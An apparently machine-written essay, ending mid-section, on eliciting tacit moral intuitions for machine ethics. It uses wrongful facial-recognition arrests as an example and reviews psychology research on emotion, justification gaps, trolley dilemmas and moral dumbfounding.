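# Eliciting tacit moral intuitions from people for use in machine ethics

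## What tacit moral intuitions are and why designers of machines ask for them

A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. Its basis is often tacit, meaning that it guides a person's judgement without the person having put it into words. Psychologists study these intuitions to learn how people think. Designers of machines ask for them because a machine that picks out suspects for the police, or looks after an elderly patient, needs some standard of right and wrong, and the people affected by its decisions often cannot state their own. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal what they value or why they judged as they did.

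### One arrest and three reasons

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. This account comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represents Dillon in his lawsuit, so it gives only one side. An employee of a sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then chose his photo from a line-up. The police got a warrant on this evidence without telling the court that a worker had described the suspect as a "regular", or that a search of licence-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. The prosecutor eventually dropped the charges.

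A woman might hear this on the radio and immediately say that it is unfair. When a friend asks why, she answers that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. When the friend asks again the next day, she says that the police kept evidence from the judge. A week later, her reason is that Dillon lost income, had to pledge the title to his truck to post bond, and never received an apology. Each time, she sincerely gives a different reason for the same verdict.

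It matters to an engineer which reason is right, because each requires a different fix. Unequal error rates require better matching software, and hidden evidence requires a procedure that shows the judge contrary findings. The lost income and the missing apology require compensation, which no change to the software would provide.

A second case helps to separate the reasons. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a Jacksonville supermarket manager, whom it calls Nick. A stranger had taken photos of Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer while pretending to be him. Facial recognition led the police to Nick, who really was the man in the photos, so there was no false match, the error in which a system takes one person for another. If the woman finds Nick's arrest just as unfair as Dillon's,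 then false matches, however unevenly they fall, cannot be her only reason. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* makes a similar distinction, arguing that the Jacksonville arrests chiefly expose a lack of guardrails rather than the bias critics often point to. That is a diagnosis of police practice, and it does not settle what any particular listener is reacting to.

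### What is tacit about an intuition

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral judgement. With an intuition, the judgement comes suddenly and without effort, and the person is unaware of the process behind it. Haidt still counts this as a kind of cognition. Someone who reacts to a story, for example, may have taken in much of it first without noticing that they were doing so. Philosophers sometimes use "intuition" in a stronger sense, to mean grasping a moral truth in a way that is more like seeing than arguing. An intuition in the psychological sense can be mistaken.

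Whatever in the story produced the woman's verdict is tacit, though the verdict itself is not, since she says it aloud. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020) observes that this defines the tacit only negatively, as what a person cannot tell on some suitable understanding of telling. Recognising a face is a stock example. Héder retells another in *Knowing your robot*, from Polanyi's time in a radiology class. The professor could not describe explicitly what students should look for in a lung X-ray. They learned by looking while he pointed and talked in rather vague terms, and they showed what they had learned on images whose correct reading the teachers had already confirmed.

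The confirmed images matter for ethics because they show that the students had acquired knowledge and not just a shared habit. There is no comparable set of arrests confirmed to be unfair, so "tacit intuition" is a safer term than "tacit knowledge" for what the woman has. Polanyi was more confident. On Héder's reading, he held that our inability to spell out moral values is no reason to think that there are none. This seems right, but it only rules out one bad argument against moral values and doesn't support any particular intuition.

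Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all the problems to which he applied his theory. The warning carries over to moral judgement, where "tacit" can mean at least three things:

- **Never yet put into words.** Nobody has asked, and a plain question would bring the answer out.
- **Hard to put into words.** The person has some grip on the matter, as the professor did with his X-rays, and can say that one case is more like it than another. Time, examples and a patient interviewer may help.
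- **Not open to introspection.** No amount of looking inward will find the source, and a researcher can only infer it from a pattern of judgements across many cases.

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) offers a rough way to tell these conditions apart. The researchers wrote 18 pairs of life-and-death dilemmas. The two stories in each pair differed in one feature. On a website, 332 volunteers rated the conduct in each story on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a moving boxcar and save five people. In its partner, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man into its path. Evan uses the man as a means, whereas Dennis only foresees that the boxcar will hit him. Other pairs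 compared action with omission, or physical contact with no contact. The average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed people pairs of stories that they had rated differently and asked them to justify the difference.

| Feature that differed | Justification accounts for the ratings | Person unsure how to justify | Person denies any moral difference |
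|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Physical contact or none | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means or as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People can apparently state the difference between acting and failing to act when asked, although some may have worked it out only then. The difference between means and side effect influenced the ratings in every pair built to test it, yet fewer than a third of the justifications could account for it. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) report a similar gap for this principle in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. Cushman and colleagues call this knowledge unconscious "or at least inexpressible". The qualification matters because a failure to answer a single request on a website cannot show whether people are unable to introspect on the basis of their judgment or merely find it hard to express. A better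 interview might have got further. However, a quarter of the volunteers had some formal education in moral philosophy, where the distinction is familiar, so the sample was presumably better placed than most to name it.

Physical contact fits none of the three senses well. People could typically name it as the basis of their ratings, but were rather unwilling to endorse it as morally valid. Designers will also meet factors that people can identify as influencing their judgements but would prefer not to be influenced by.

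### Machine ethics and its three designs

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own decisions take moral considerations into account. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) uses the term only for the philosophical study and calls the construction artificial morality, but the wider usage covers both. One of her modest examples is whether a robot vacuum cleaner should drive around a ladybird, and somebody has built a prototype that takes animals' lives into account. Others are how insistently a care system should remind a person to take medicine, and how long it should wait before alerting the relatives of somebody who has not moved for a while.

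An ordinary face search has moral consequences but does not process moral considerations. In the philosopher James Moor's classification, which Misselhorn sets out, it is an "ethical impact agent", like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A search program that refused to run on very grainy photos would have a moral value built into it. A program that weighed the seriousness of each crime against the risk to an innocent person would be an explicit ethical agent, the kind Moor thinks designers should aim for.

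Designers usually build ethics into a machine by writing rules in advance (the top-down approach), letting it learn from human judgements (bottom-up), or mixing the two (hybrid).

In a rule-based approach, the programmer formulates principles such as "maximise utility" or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and the software derives what to do in a given situation. Misselhorn notes that it is hard to get from an abstract principle to a particular case. A utilitarian program, for instance, has no natural point at which to stop counting consequences. Designers who start from a ready-made theory also need data about people to test an assumption that *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) identifies in many such designs, namely that abstract theories reflect the moral priorities of individuals.

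People's reactions to cases also expose gaps in rules that sound fine. After hearing about Dillon, many people would probably propose that police never arrest anyone on a face search alone. The police in his case could claim they followed that rule, since they also had a witness. The ACLU replies that the line-up was unreliable because a false match often resembles the real suspect, so a witness who sees the lookalike among random filler photos will tend to choose him. Someone who accepts this and still finds the arrest unfair wants something the rule leaves out, perhaps evidence that does not depend on the face.

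A learning design trains a machine on human judgements. The best-known example is Delphi, a system that predicts whether people would approve of an action. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), it was trained using 1.7 million annotations. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains that such indirect methods are attractive because designers can draw on tacit judgement by presenting examples of good conduct, without anyone having to specify principles, on the assumption that "we know it when we see it".

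Machines that learn from verdicts have considerable drawbacks. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) warns that they are susceptible to bias in their training data. Misselhorn adds that their behaviour is hard to predict and their decisions are hard to reconstruct, and she would restrict the approach to controlled laboratory conditions. The two Florida arrests illustrate another difficulty. The label "unfair" alone does not indicate which feature of a case prompted it. If false matches and hidden evidence always occur together in the training examples, the machine cannot separate their effects. So even a machine that learns from verdicts benefits when somebody chooses the cases carefully and asks for reasons.

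A mixed design starts from a fixed framework of values and lets learning adapt it to the setting. It therefore needs principles that people endorse as well as their judgements about cases, and a way to resolve conflicts between the two. The usual candidate is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they fit. Misselhorn finds mixed designs promising, though still at an early stage. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) is less favourable and reports the criticism that mixtures without an explicit ethical theory inherit both the rigidity of rules and the opacity of learning. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, also argues for building "bottom-up", but he uses the term more broadly than training on verdicts, to mean close attention to the human practice in which the machine will work, which for a face search would include warrants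 and line-ups.

If a designer collected only the principles that people state, the results from Cushman and colleagues suggest that some of the distinctions affecting people's judgments would be lost. Rules drawn from their volunteers' justifications would capture the difference between action and omission but mostly miss the one between means and side effect. The loss is not always large, since in four of the six pairs that tested means against side effect, the average ratings differed by less than a third of a point. A machine trained only on the ratings would have the opposite problem, because it would learn the influence of physical contact, which people were reluctant to defend.

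### Judgements as a target and judgements as evidence

A designer may treat data on people's moral judgments as a target, in which case the machine succeeds to the extent that it matches those judgments. *Position* (2026) describes work of this sort. The Moral Machine experiment, for example, collected responses to dilemmas about autonomous vehicles on a large scale, and researchers can use such datasets to compare models' outputs with human decisions. *Position* classes this work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people actually value.

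Alternatively, a designer may treat the judgements as evidence about what is right, though it can mislead and other evidence can outweigh it. The philosopher W. D. Ross took this view when he called the moral convictions of thoughtful and educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense-perception in natural science.

The choice has practical effects. The ACLU mentions Dillon's wife and daughter, and the Florida Trib describes the toys in Nick's home. Suppose listeners judge such an arrest more unfair when the man has a family. A machine built to match their judgments will learn to be more careful with fathers. A designer who treats the reactions as evidence will first ask whether having children should affect how sure the police must be, and may well discount that part of the response.

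*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), which quotes Ross, objects to building machines on intuitions, even those of professional ethicists. Nobody can check that expert intuitions conform to valid principles without first identifying those principles in some other way, and anybody who can do that may as well start from them. Experts also disagree, and morally irrelevant features of a situation can sway people's intuitions. This is a strong objection to treating intuitions as an authority. It seems weaker against Ross's comparison of intuition to perception, because perception is fallible too and scientists still begin from it. But scientists can check one instrument against another, and it is much less clear what moral intuitions could be checked against.

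Haidt's theory, which gives intuition the leading part in moral judgement, describes how people judge, not how they ought to. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, according to which following moral intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy. Matching people's intuitions is still a sensible aim for some machines. For example, how obtrusively a care system should remind someone about lunch depends largely on how that person reacts. An arrest is different, because the public may be wrong about what the suspect is owed.

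To elicit these intuitions, researchers choose cases and participants, ask for judgements and reasons, and check whether the reasons explain the judgements. Designers then build the results into a machine, and somebody has to decide which answers should count.

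## How far moral judgement depends on emotion and the body

A woman who hears about Robert Dillon's arrest and says that it is unfair may also feel her jaw tighten. Anyone who wants to learn from her reaction needs to know whether the feeling helped produce her judgement or only accompanied it. An interviewer should ask about such feelings if they contribute much to moral judgement, but if they contribute little, her answers will mostly describe her body and reveal little about why she thinks the arrest is unfair.

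Philosophers have long disagreed about emotion's role in moral judgement. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, contrasts Plato and Kant, who were wary of emotion as a threat to moral reasoning, with Aristotle, who thought that virtue includes feeling the right emotion to the right degree, and with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Prégent argues that even the rationalists eventually gave emotion some role, since Kant needed a feeling of respect for the moral law. Hume also distinguished violent passions from calm ones, which cause almost no sensation and which people therefore mistake for reason. If he was right, someone can judge from emotion without having a bodily sensation, such as a tight jaw, to report.

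Researchers can show that emotion accompanies moral judgement by measuring people's bodily responses, or asking about their feelings, while they judge. Showing that emotion influences judgement requires changing people's emotion while keeping the case the same, and checking whether their verdict changes. Showing that emotion is necessary requires finding people who lack the emotion and cannot make the judgement normally. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

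### The models of Haidt and Greene

In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, a person who hears about an event has an intuition and immediately makes a judgement. Conscious reasoning usually comes afterwards, when the person looks for reasons to support the judgement. The person then offers these reasons to others, and any that persuade do so mainly by prompting a new intuition in the listener. A listener may also adopt the judgement simply because her friends hold it.

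Haidt allows two exceptions. People can sometimes reason their way to a verdict against their intuition, though he thinks this is rare and happens mostly when the intuition is weak. They can also imagine themselves in the position of someone else, such as the officer who had to find the suspect, and so gain a second intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt's model predicts that people will keep a moral judgement even after their reasons for it have failed, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. It also suggests that changing someone's gut reaction should change their judgement even when the facts stay the same. But Haidt treats intuition as a form of cognition, so evidence that intuition drives moral judgement does not necessarily show that emotion does.

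The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed a dual-process model of moral judgement, in which a quick emotional response can conflict with slower deliberation. In his standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The thought of pushing him sets off an emotional aversion, while deliberation involves comparing five deaths with one. If the aversion is stronger, the person refuses to push, which is the typical answer of deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rules. If deliberation overrides the aversion, the person gives the utilitarian answer, which is to push. When the same choice requires only pulling a lever, the aversion is weak and most people are willing to act.

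Greene therefore gives deliberation a more regular role than Haidt does. His model predicts that people with blunted emotions will be unusually willing to push the man but about as willing as other people to pull the lever. It also predicts that people will be less willing to cause a death by personal force (using their own muscles) than by a mechanism.

Brain imaging gave the model some early support. *Cold or calculating?* describes studies in which utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas went with more activity in areas involved in deliberation, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. However, its own result is that such answers reflect a decreased emotional aversion to harming. Somebody who would push the man may therefore have thought harder than other people, or may just feel less aversion to harming him.

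### What people feel while they judge

In *Body Maps of Moral Concerns*, Atari, Mostafazadeh Davani and Dehghani (2020) asked people to show where in the body they felt moral reactions. They randomly assigned 596 people to read about different kinds of moral violation and had them colour in their sensations on two silhouettes. The patterns varied with the kind of violation and with whether the participant was liberal or conservative. The researchers found similar results in a nationally representative sample of 300.

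The drawings are good evidence that people can connect moral violations with places in the body, but weaker evidence about what happens in the body itself. English speakers say that cruelty is sickening and that injustice makes their blood boil, and some participants may have been illustrating these phrases rather than what they felt. Psychologists still dispute whether moral offences provoke physical disgust or whether people just use "disgusting" as a strong word for "wrong".

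Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) point out in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* that moral tasks consistently activate brain areas that process emotion, but that scans cannot show whether this activity causes the judgement or results from it. The woman might first judge the arrest unfair and then get angry as a result.

People who are more easily disgusted tend to judge moral violations more harshly, but the association is modest. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so disgust sensitivity and harshness share about 5% of their variation. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that the link is not specific to disgust or morality, because sensitivity to many feelings predicts extreme answers to many kinds of evaluative question. Some people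 may simply react strongly and choose answers at the ends of the scale.

### Making people disgusted

The obvious way to test whether emotion influences moral judgement is to give people a feeling unrelated to the case they are judging. In a well-known experiment with 57 participants, those who had drunk something bitter judged moral violations more severely than those who had drunk something sweet or neutral. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi et al., 2020) reports a repeat of this experiment in many laboratories, each of which randomly assigned participants to a bitter, neutral or sweet drink and asked them how wrong the behaviour was in six short stories.

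Attempts to replicate the experiment did not reproduce the effect. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, which records these attempts, reports that some differences ran in the opposite direction and every confidence interval included zero. The statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

Landy and Goodwin (2015) had already reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* They combined 50 studies that induced disgust in various ways, and found that it made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. Journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. After correcting for this, they found an effect of -0.01, which is effectively zero. They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

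This counts against the idea that any passing feeling will change a moral judgement, so a minor unpleasant experience, such as a bad-tasting drink, probably will not seriously distort interview data.

But the arrest itself caused the woman's anger, and the experiments with drinks and smells do not test feelings that a case arouses. Such feelings are hard to test. A researcher could make her angrier by telling her about Dillon's daughter, but that new fact might change her verdict even if the anger had no effect. Studies of brain damage partly avoid this difficulty, because people with different emotional capacities can read the same story.

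### Judging with blunted emotions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Adults who suffer damage to both sides of it generally keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but lose much of their capacity for compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs and colleagues compared six such patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients had abnormally weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures. Researchers use skin conductance to measure arousal because skin conducts electricity better when it sweats.

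Each participant read 50 scenarios, 18 of which involved no moral question. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as whether to push somebody off a bridge. The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, but the six patients were more willing than the other two groups to act in the personal ones.

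The whole difference came from 13 personal dilemmas on which people in the comparison groups disagreed, such as whether to smother a baby to save several people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. In the other eight personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients and nearly everyone else said no.

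Greene's model predicts most of this, and the study is probably the strongest evidence that normal moral judgement sometimes requires emotion. However, people with severely reduced guilt and empathy still rejected some highly emotional acts in the normal way. A separate group of readers had rated the proposed actions in the eight easy dilemmas about as emotional as those in the 13 hard ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit rules. A rule against harming people and a rule in favour of the greatest benefit both forbid abandoning the baby, but they conflict over smothering it, and there the patients lacked the feeling that usually settles the matter.

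The study had only six patients, although the pattern held in all 13 dilemmas. The scenarios also ended with "Would you...?" rather than "Is it wrong to...?", and a person could think that smothering the baby is wrong but admit that she would do it. All of the patients had acquired their injuries as adults, so they may have needed emotion in childhood to learn the rules they later relied on.

*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several groups who lean towards utilitarian answers in hard personal dilemmas, including people with traumatic injuries to the frontal lobes and people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. According to its title, so do people high in alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. This should worry anyone who collects moral intuitions by interview, because the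 people who find it hardest to talk about their feelings may also judge differently from others.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, approved of utilitarian options less often than the comparison group and showed more emotional arousal in skin measurements. Together, these findings link lower arousal to greater willingness to sacrifice one person. However, the hippocampus also helps people imagine scenes, so the damage may have changed how these patients pictured the dilemma as well as how they felt about it.

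### Unfairness and the ultimatum game

Unfairness is more common than dilemmas about pushing a man off a bridge, and it is closer to what bothers people about a wrongful arrest. Most laboratory work on unfairness uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide it that way. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, in some experiments about half the time, even though the players meet only once and a responder who cared only about money would accept any amount.

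Rejecting an offer shows that the responder is willing to give up money for something. This is not quite the same as judging the offer unfair, because people can think an offer is unfair and still take the money.

Anger seems to be part of the explanation. Gilam and colleagues (2015) cite a study in which anger linked the size of an offer to the response, with angrier players accepting less. Changing the emotion also appears to change the behaviour. Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, review experiments in which people rejected more offers when put in a negative mood, and fewer when encouraged to reinterpret the situation so that it upset them less. The mood experiments call for some caution because they resemble the disgust experiments that replicated so poorly. Reinterpretation is a more relevant test because it acts on the feeling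 that the offer itself provokes, but a player who thinks about an offer differently may also come to believe that it is less unfair.

#### Offers from people and from computers

In an early experiment on the body's role, researchers recorded the skin conductance of 30 students as they played the game. Conductance was higher for unfair offers than for fair ones, and higher conductance was associated with rejection. This pattern appeared only when the students thought the offers came from a person, and not when a computer made the same unfair offers.

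The evidence does not show that the body responds to mistreatment and not just to a disappointing sum, although this result suggests that it does. Such a response would matter for research on machines, since people might have weaker bodily reactions to an unfair decision by a face search program than to the same decision by a detective. Dunn and colleagues ran a version of the same game with 51 adults aged 18 to 65. Each received 20 offers to divide £10, ranging from an equal split to £1. The researchers told them that previous players had proposed half of the offers and that a computer had generated the rest at random.

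Unfair offers from people made the players angrier than unfair offers from the computer, and the players rated them as less fair. They also rejected more of the unfair offers from people, although this difference was not clear in every analysis. The players' skin response, a measure of sweating, was stronger for offers they went on to reject than for offers they accepted. But it did not differ between human and computer proposers, so it did not match the players' harsher view of unfair offers from people.

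Neither experiment isolates the difference between a human and a machine, because a person who keeps £9 and offers £1 has chosen that split, while the computer picks numbers at random. People might object more to a computer whose designers had programmed it to keep most of the money.

#### Sensing one's own heartbeat

Interoception is the sensing of one's own bodily states, such as heartbeat. If bodily reactions influence decisions by being felt, they should matter more to people who are good at feeling them. Dunn and colleagues tested this by asking the same players to count their heartbeats over short periods without taking their pulse. They compared the count with an electrical recording of the heart:

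error = |actual beats − counted beats| ÷ actual beats × 100

Someone who counts 30 heartbeats when there were 40 has an error of 25%, close to the study's average of 26.5%. Players' errors ranged from under 2% to nearly 58%.

The researchers also calculated how much more each player's skin responded to rejected offers than to accepted ones. This difference predicted how often players rejected offers only when the researchers took interoception into account. Among players who sensed their heartbeat well, those with a bigger difference rejected more offers. There was no clear relationship among players who sensed it poorly.

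Dunn and colleagues think that this is hard to explain if the body's reaction is only a by-product of a decision made in the brain, because it shouldn't matter how well people can feel a by-product. The argument is clever, and it counts for something because nobody has a good way to test a healthy person's brain disconnected from her body. But the study only observed differences between people, so something else may have both strengthened the connection between arousal and choice in some players and made them better at counting heartbeats. The researchers checked several possible explanations, including age, estimated IQ and skill at judging time, and the result held. However, it is based on 38 players, after the researchers excluded people with incomplete data, people who never rejected or never accepted an offer, and three outliers. The same analysis with changes in heart rate found no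 such effect.

Players with poor interoception also rejected as many offers overall as players with good interoception. They objected to unfairness despite sensing their bodies poorly, so feeling one's bodily reactions cannot be necessary for objecting. But players with good interoception rated unfair offers as more unfair. People asked to attend to their bodies before judging an arrest might therefore judge it more harshly, though the study did not train anyone to do this.

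Regulation matters as well as perception. Players whose heart rate varied more at rest, which many psychologists take as a sign of good emotion regulation, rejected fewer offers. Calling rejection a failure of self-control would assume that taking the money is the sensible choice. Dunn and colleagues point out that rejecting a stingy offer costs the individual money but may help the group by upholding its norms, and a calm person might reject it for that reason.

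#### Unfairness to somebody else

The woman who hears about Dillon on the radio has lost nothing herself. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010) studied this sort of position in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?* They had 34 Italian volunteers respond to proposed divisions of €10, in some rounds for themselves and in others on behalf of a future participant, who would receive a share of the money.

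| | Playing for oneself | Playing for a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all offers rejected | 36% | 38% |
| Skin response when rejecting €1 (0 is the person's own average) | 0.56 | -0.09 |
| Reported feeling about a €1 offer | Negative | Negative, but weaker |

People rejected unfair offers just as readily for a stranger as for themselves, but only rejections for themselves came with a rise in skin conductance. In a control task, where a computer gave money away and there was no proposer, they rejected very little. So the players were objecting to unfair divisions rather than small amounts, and they did not need a strong bodily reaction to do so.

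This is strong evidence against the view that arousal drives every rejection, but it does not show that the players judged without emotion. They reported bad feelings about the stranger's €1 offer when asked afterwards. Skin conductance measures arousal and can miss a mild feeling, which Hume would presumably have called a calm passion.

Researchers studying wrongful arrests should not use strong bodily reactions to identify serious moral judgements. People who fear that the police will mistake them for somebody else may sweat more over Dillon's story than people without that fear. An interviewer who listened only to the fearful group would miss many others who object on Dillon's behalf.

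Koenigs and colleagues also report that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than other people do, which is surprising if their emotions are blunted. The researchers' explanation is that the damage weakens concern for others, which the moral dilemmas call on, but also makes it harder to control irritation at a personal slight, which the ultimatum game provokes. Asking whether these patients have "less emotion" is therefore not very helpful, since the answer depends on which emotion is involved and who is affected.

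### Feelings as learned information

The philosopher Joshua May defends a rationalist view in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that moral judgement is mostly inference, much of it quick and unconscious, and that experiments on incidental feelings have found effects too small to show otherwise. On this view, the volunteers in Cushman and colleagues' study were reasoning when they distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, even though they could not explain how they did so.

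Some of the disagreement with Haidt is about words. Haidt reserves "reasoning" for conscious thought, so what May calls unconscious reasoning closely resembles what Haidt calls intuition. The substantive question is whether feelings contribute anything that unconscious inference would not. The judgements of the patients with prefrontal damage suggest that feelings do, at least in hard dilemmas, but a rationalist can reply that the damage may have impaired more than feeling.

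Another philosopher, Peter Railton, rejects the assumption that feeling and information are opposed. He thinks people acquire moral understanding through the same general learning processes they use for everything else. They learn from experience what to expect, and use this to model a situation, including who is acting, what the action will cause, and what kind of person would do it. A feeling can then reflect what someone has learned. A retired detective who is uneasy about a line-up may be responding to a hundred earlier ones, even if she cannot say what is wrong with this one. However, someone who has only seen line-ups on television may feel just as uneasy.

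Railton supported this account with new versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die. In another, you can beckon to a large man, who will step forward and stop the trolley with his body. In both cases, five people live and one dies. 87% of Railton's students would wave, but only 42% would beckon. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton concluded that people were judging the character of somebody who would do such a thing. A theory about personal force cannot explain the difference, because you use no force in either case.

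His largest group had 45 students from his own ethics class. The two stories also differ in more than the gesture, because the beckoned man's death is the means of saving the others, while the death of the man who sees the wave is a side effect. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, wrote the two missing versions, so that each gesture appeared in one story where the death was a means and one where it was a side effect. They gave all four stories to 305 students at the University of Limerick. The gesture made no difference to whether people would act. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant acting was more right, the average was 5.02 when the death was a side effect and 3.22 when it was a means.

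They then tested 2,213 people in Ireland, Britain and the United States with a wider set of stories. When the death was a side effect and nobody used personal force, about 79% thought they should act. Personal force lowered this by about 12 percentage points, and using the victim as a means lowered it by about 24. In one story, though, a majority approved of pushing. You are getting off a crowded bus next to a large man when a suicide bomber runs at the doors, and you can save the passengers by shoving the man into the bomber. Depending on the version, 56% or 72% would shove him.

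Personal force also influences moral judgement outside English-speaking countries. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* and found the effect in Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the agent intended the harm as a means, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere.

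These results count against a simple version of Greene's model, in which only muscular force triggers the emotional response, but they do not refute a more flexible one. People may find it more upsetting to use a man's death than to foresee it, and McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell, because they did not measure emotion. But if anything people object to may count as emotionally aversive, the model can accommodate almost any result. Railton's account has a similar weakness. Trust in the person who acts predicted participants' choices in the larger study, as he would expect, but people may equally lose trust in somebody because they think the act was wrong. Testing both models requires studies that measure the feeling separately from the verdict.

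### Why there is no single percentage

The closest thing to a figure for how much moral judgement depends on emotion comes from Dunn and colleagues, who found that the combination of skin response and interoception explained an extra 15% of the variation in rejection rates. But this describes differences among 38 people, not how much emotion contributed to any one decision. If everyone had sensed their heartbeat equally well, the combination would have explained none of the variation, even if bodily feelings had influenced every player.

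The 15% cannot be divided between the two components, because a strong skin response and good interoception predicted rejections only in combination.

How far moral judgement depends on emotion also varies with the case. Prefrontal damage had no detectable effect on judgements about the lever dilemmas or the easy personal ones, but a large effect on the hard personal ones, so a researcher could produce almost any overall percentage by changing the mix of dilemmas. The answer also varies with what the researcher measures. People rejected unfair offers as often on a stranger's behalf as on their own, but their skin responses were quite different.

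An easier question to answer is whether a particular person's verdict on a particular case would change if the feeling did. The woman in the example still thought Dillon's arrest was unfair a week later, when she had presumably calmed down. She evidently did not have to stay angry to keep thinking so, although anger may have first drawn her attention to the case.

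## How much people can say about why they judged as they did

The woman who heard about Robert Dillon's arrest gave her friend three reasons in a week for the same judgement. She may have had all three from the start and mentioned them one at a time, or she may have known only that the arrest seemed unfair and found something to say whenever her friend asked. Her answers would sound the same either way, so they can't show which explanation is right. To investigate this, psychologists have tried arguing people out of their reasons to see whether they still hold the judgement. They have also set up choices in which the researcher knows what influenced people and can compare it with what they say.

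### The story of Julie and Mark

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes the best-known attempt to argue people out of their reasons. Lund University's psychology department issued the report, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia about two stories written so that nobody comes to harm. In one, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. For comparison, the students also discussed the story of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his wife, where arguments on both sides are easy to find.

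Each student said whether the act was OK and gave reasons, and the interviewer then argued back. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer brought up the contraception. If a student said the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they could not explain why the act was wrong but just knew it was, which is the moral dumbfounding that Haidt's model predicts.

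Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some students were puzzled and flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly repeated that it was just wrong. Students also said this without giving a reason more often about the siblings than about Heinz. Haidt thought the results supported his view that intuition comes first and reasons follow. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, likewise say that people's inability to justify strong moral convictions is a central reason to think that moral judgement is rapid and unconscious.

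At the end, 68% of the students still condemned the siblings. That figure includes anyone who had a good reason and thought the interviewer had failed to answer it, so the share who were dumbfounded may be lower.

### Whether the students had run out of reasons

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its reassurances were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that their relationship would be unharmed and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them. Someone who expects bad consequences has an ordinary reason to object, even if an interviewer assures them that nobody came to harm.

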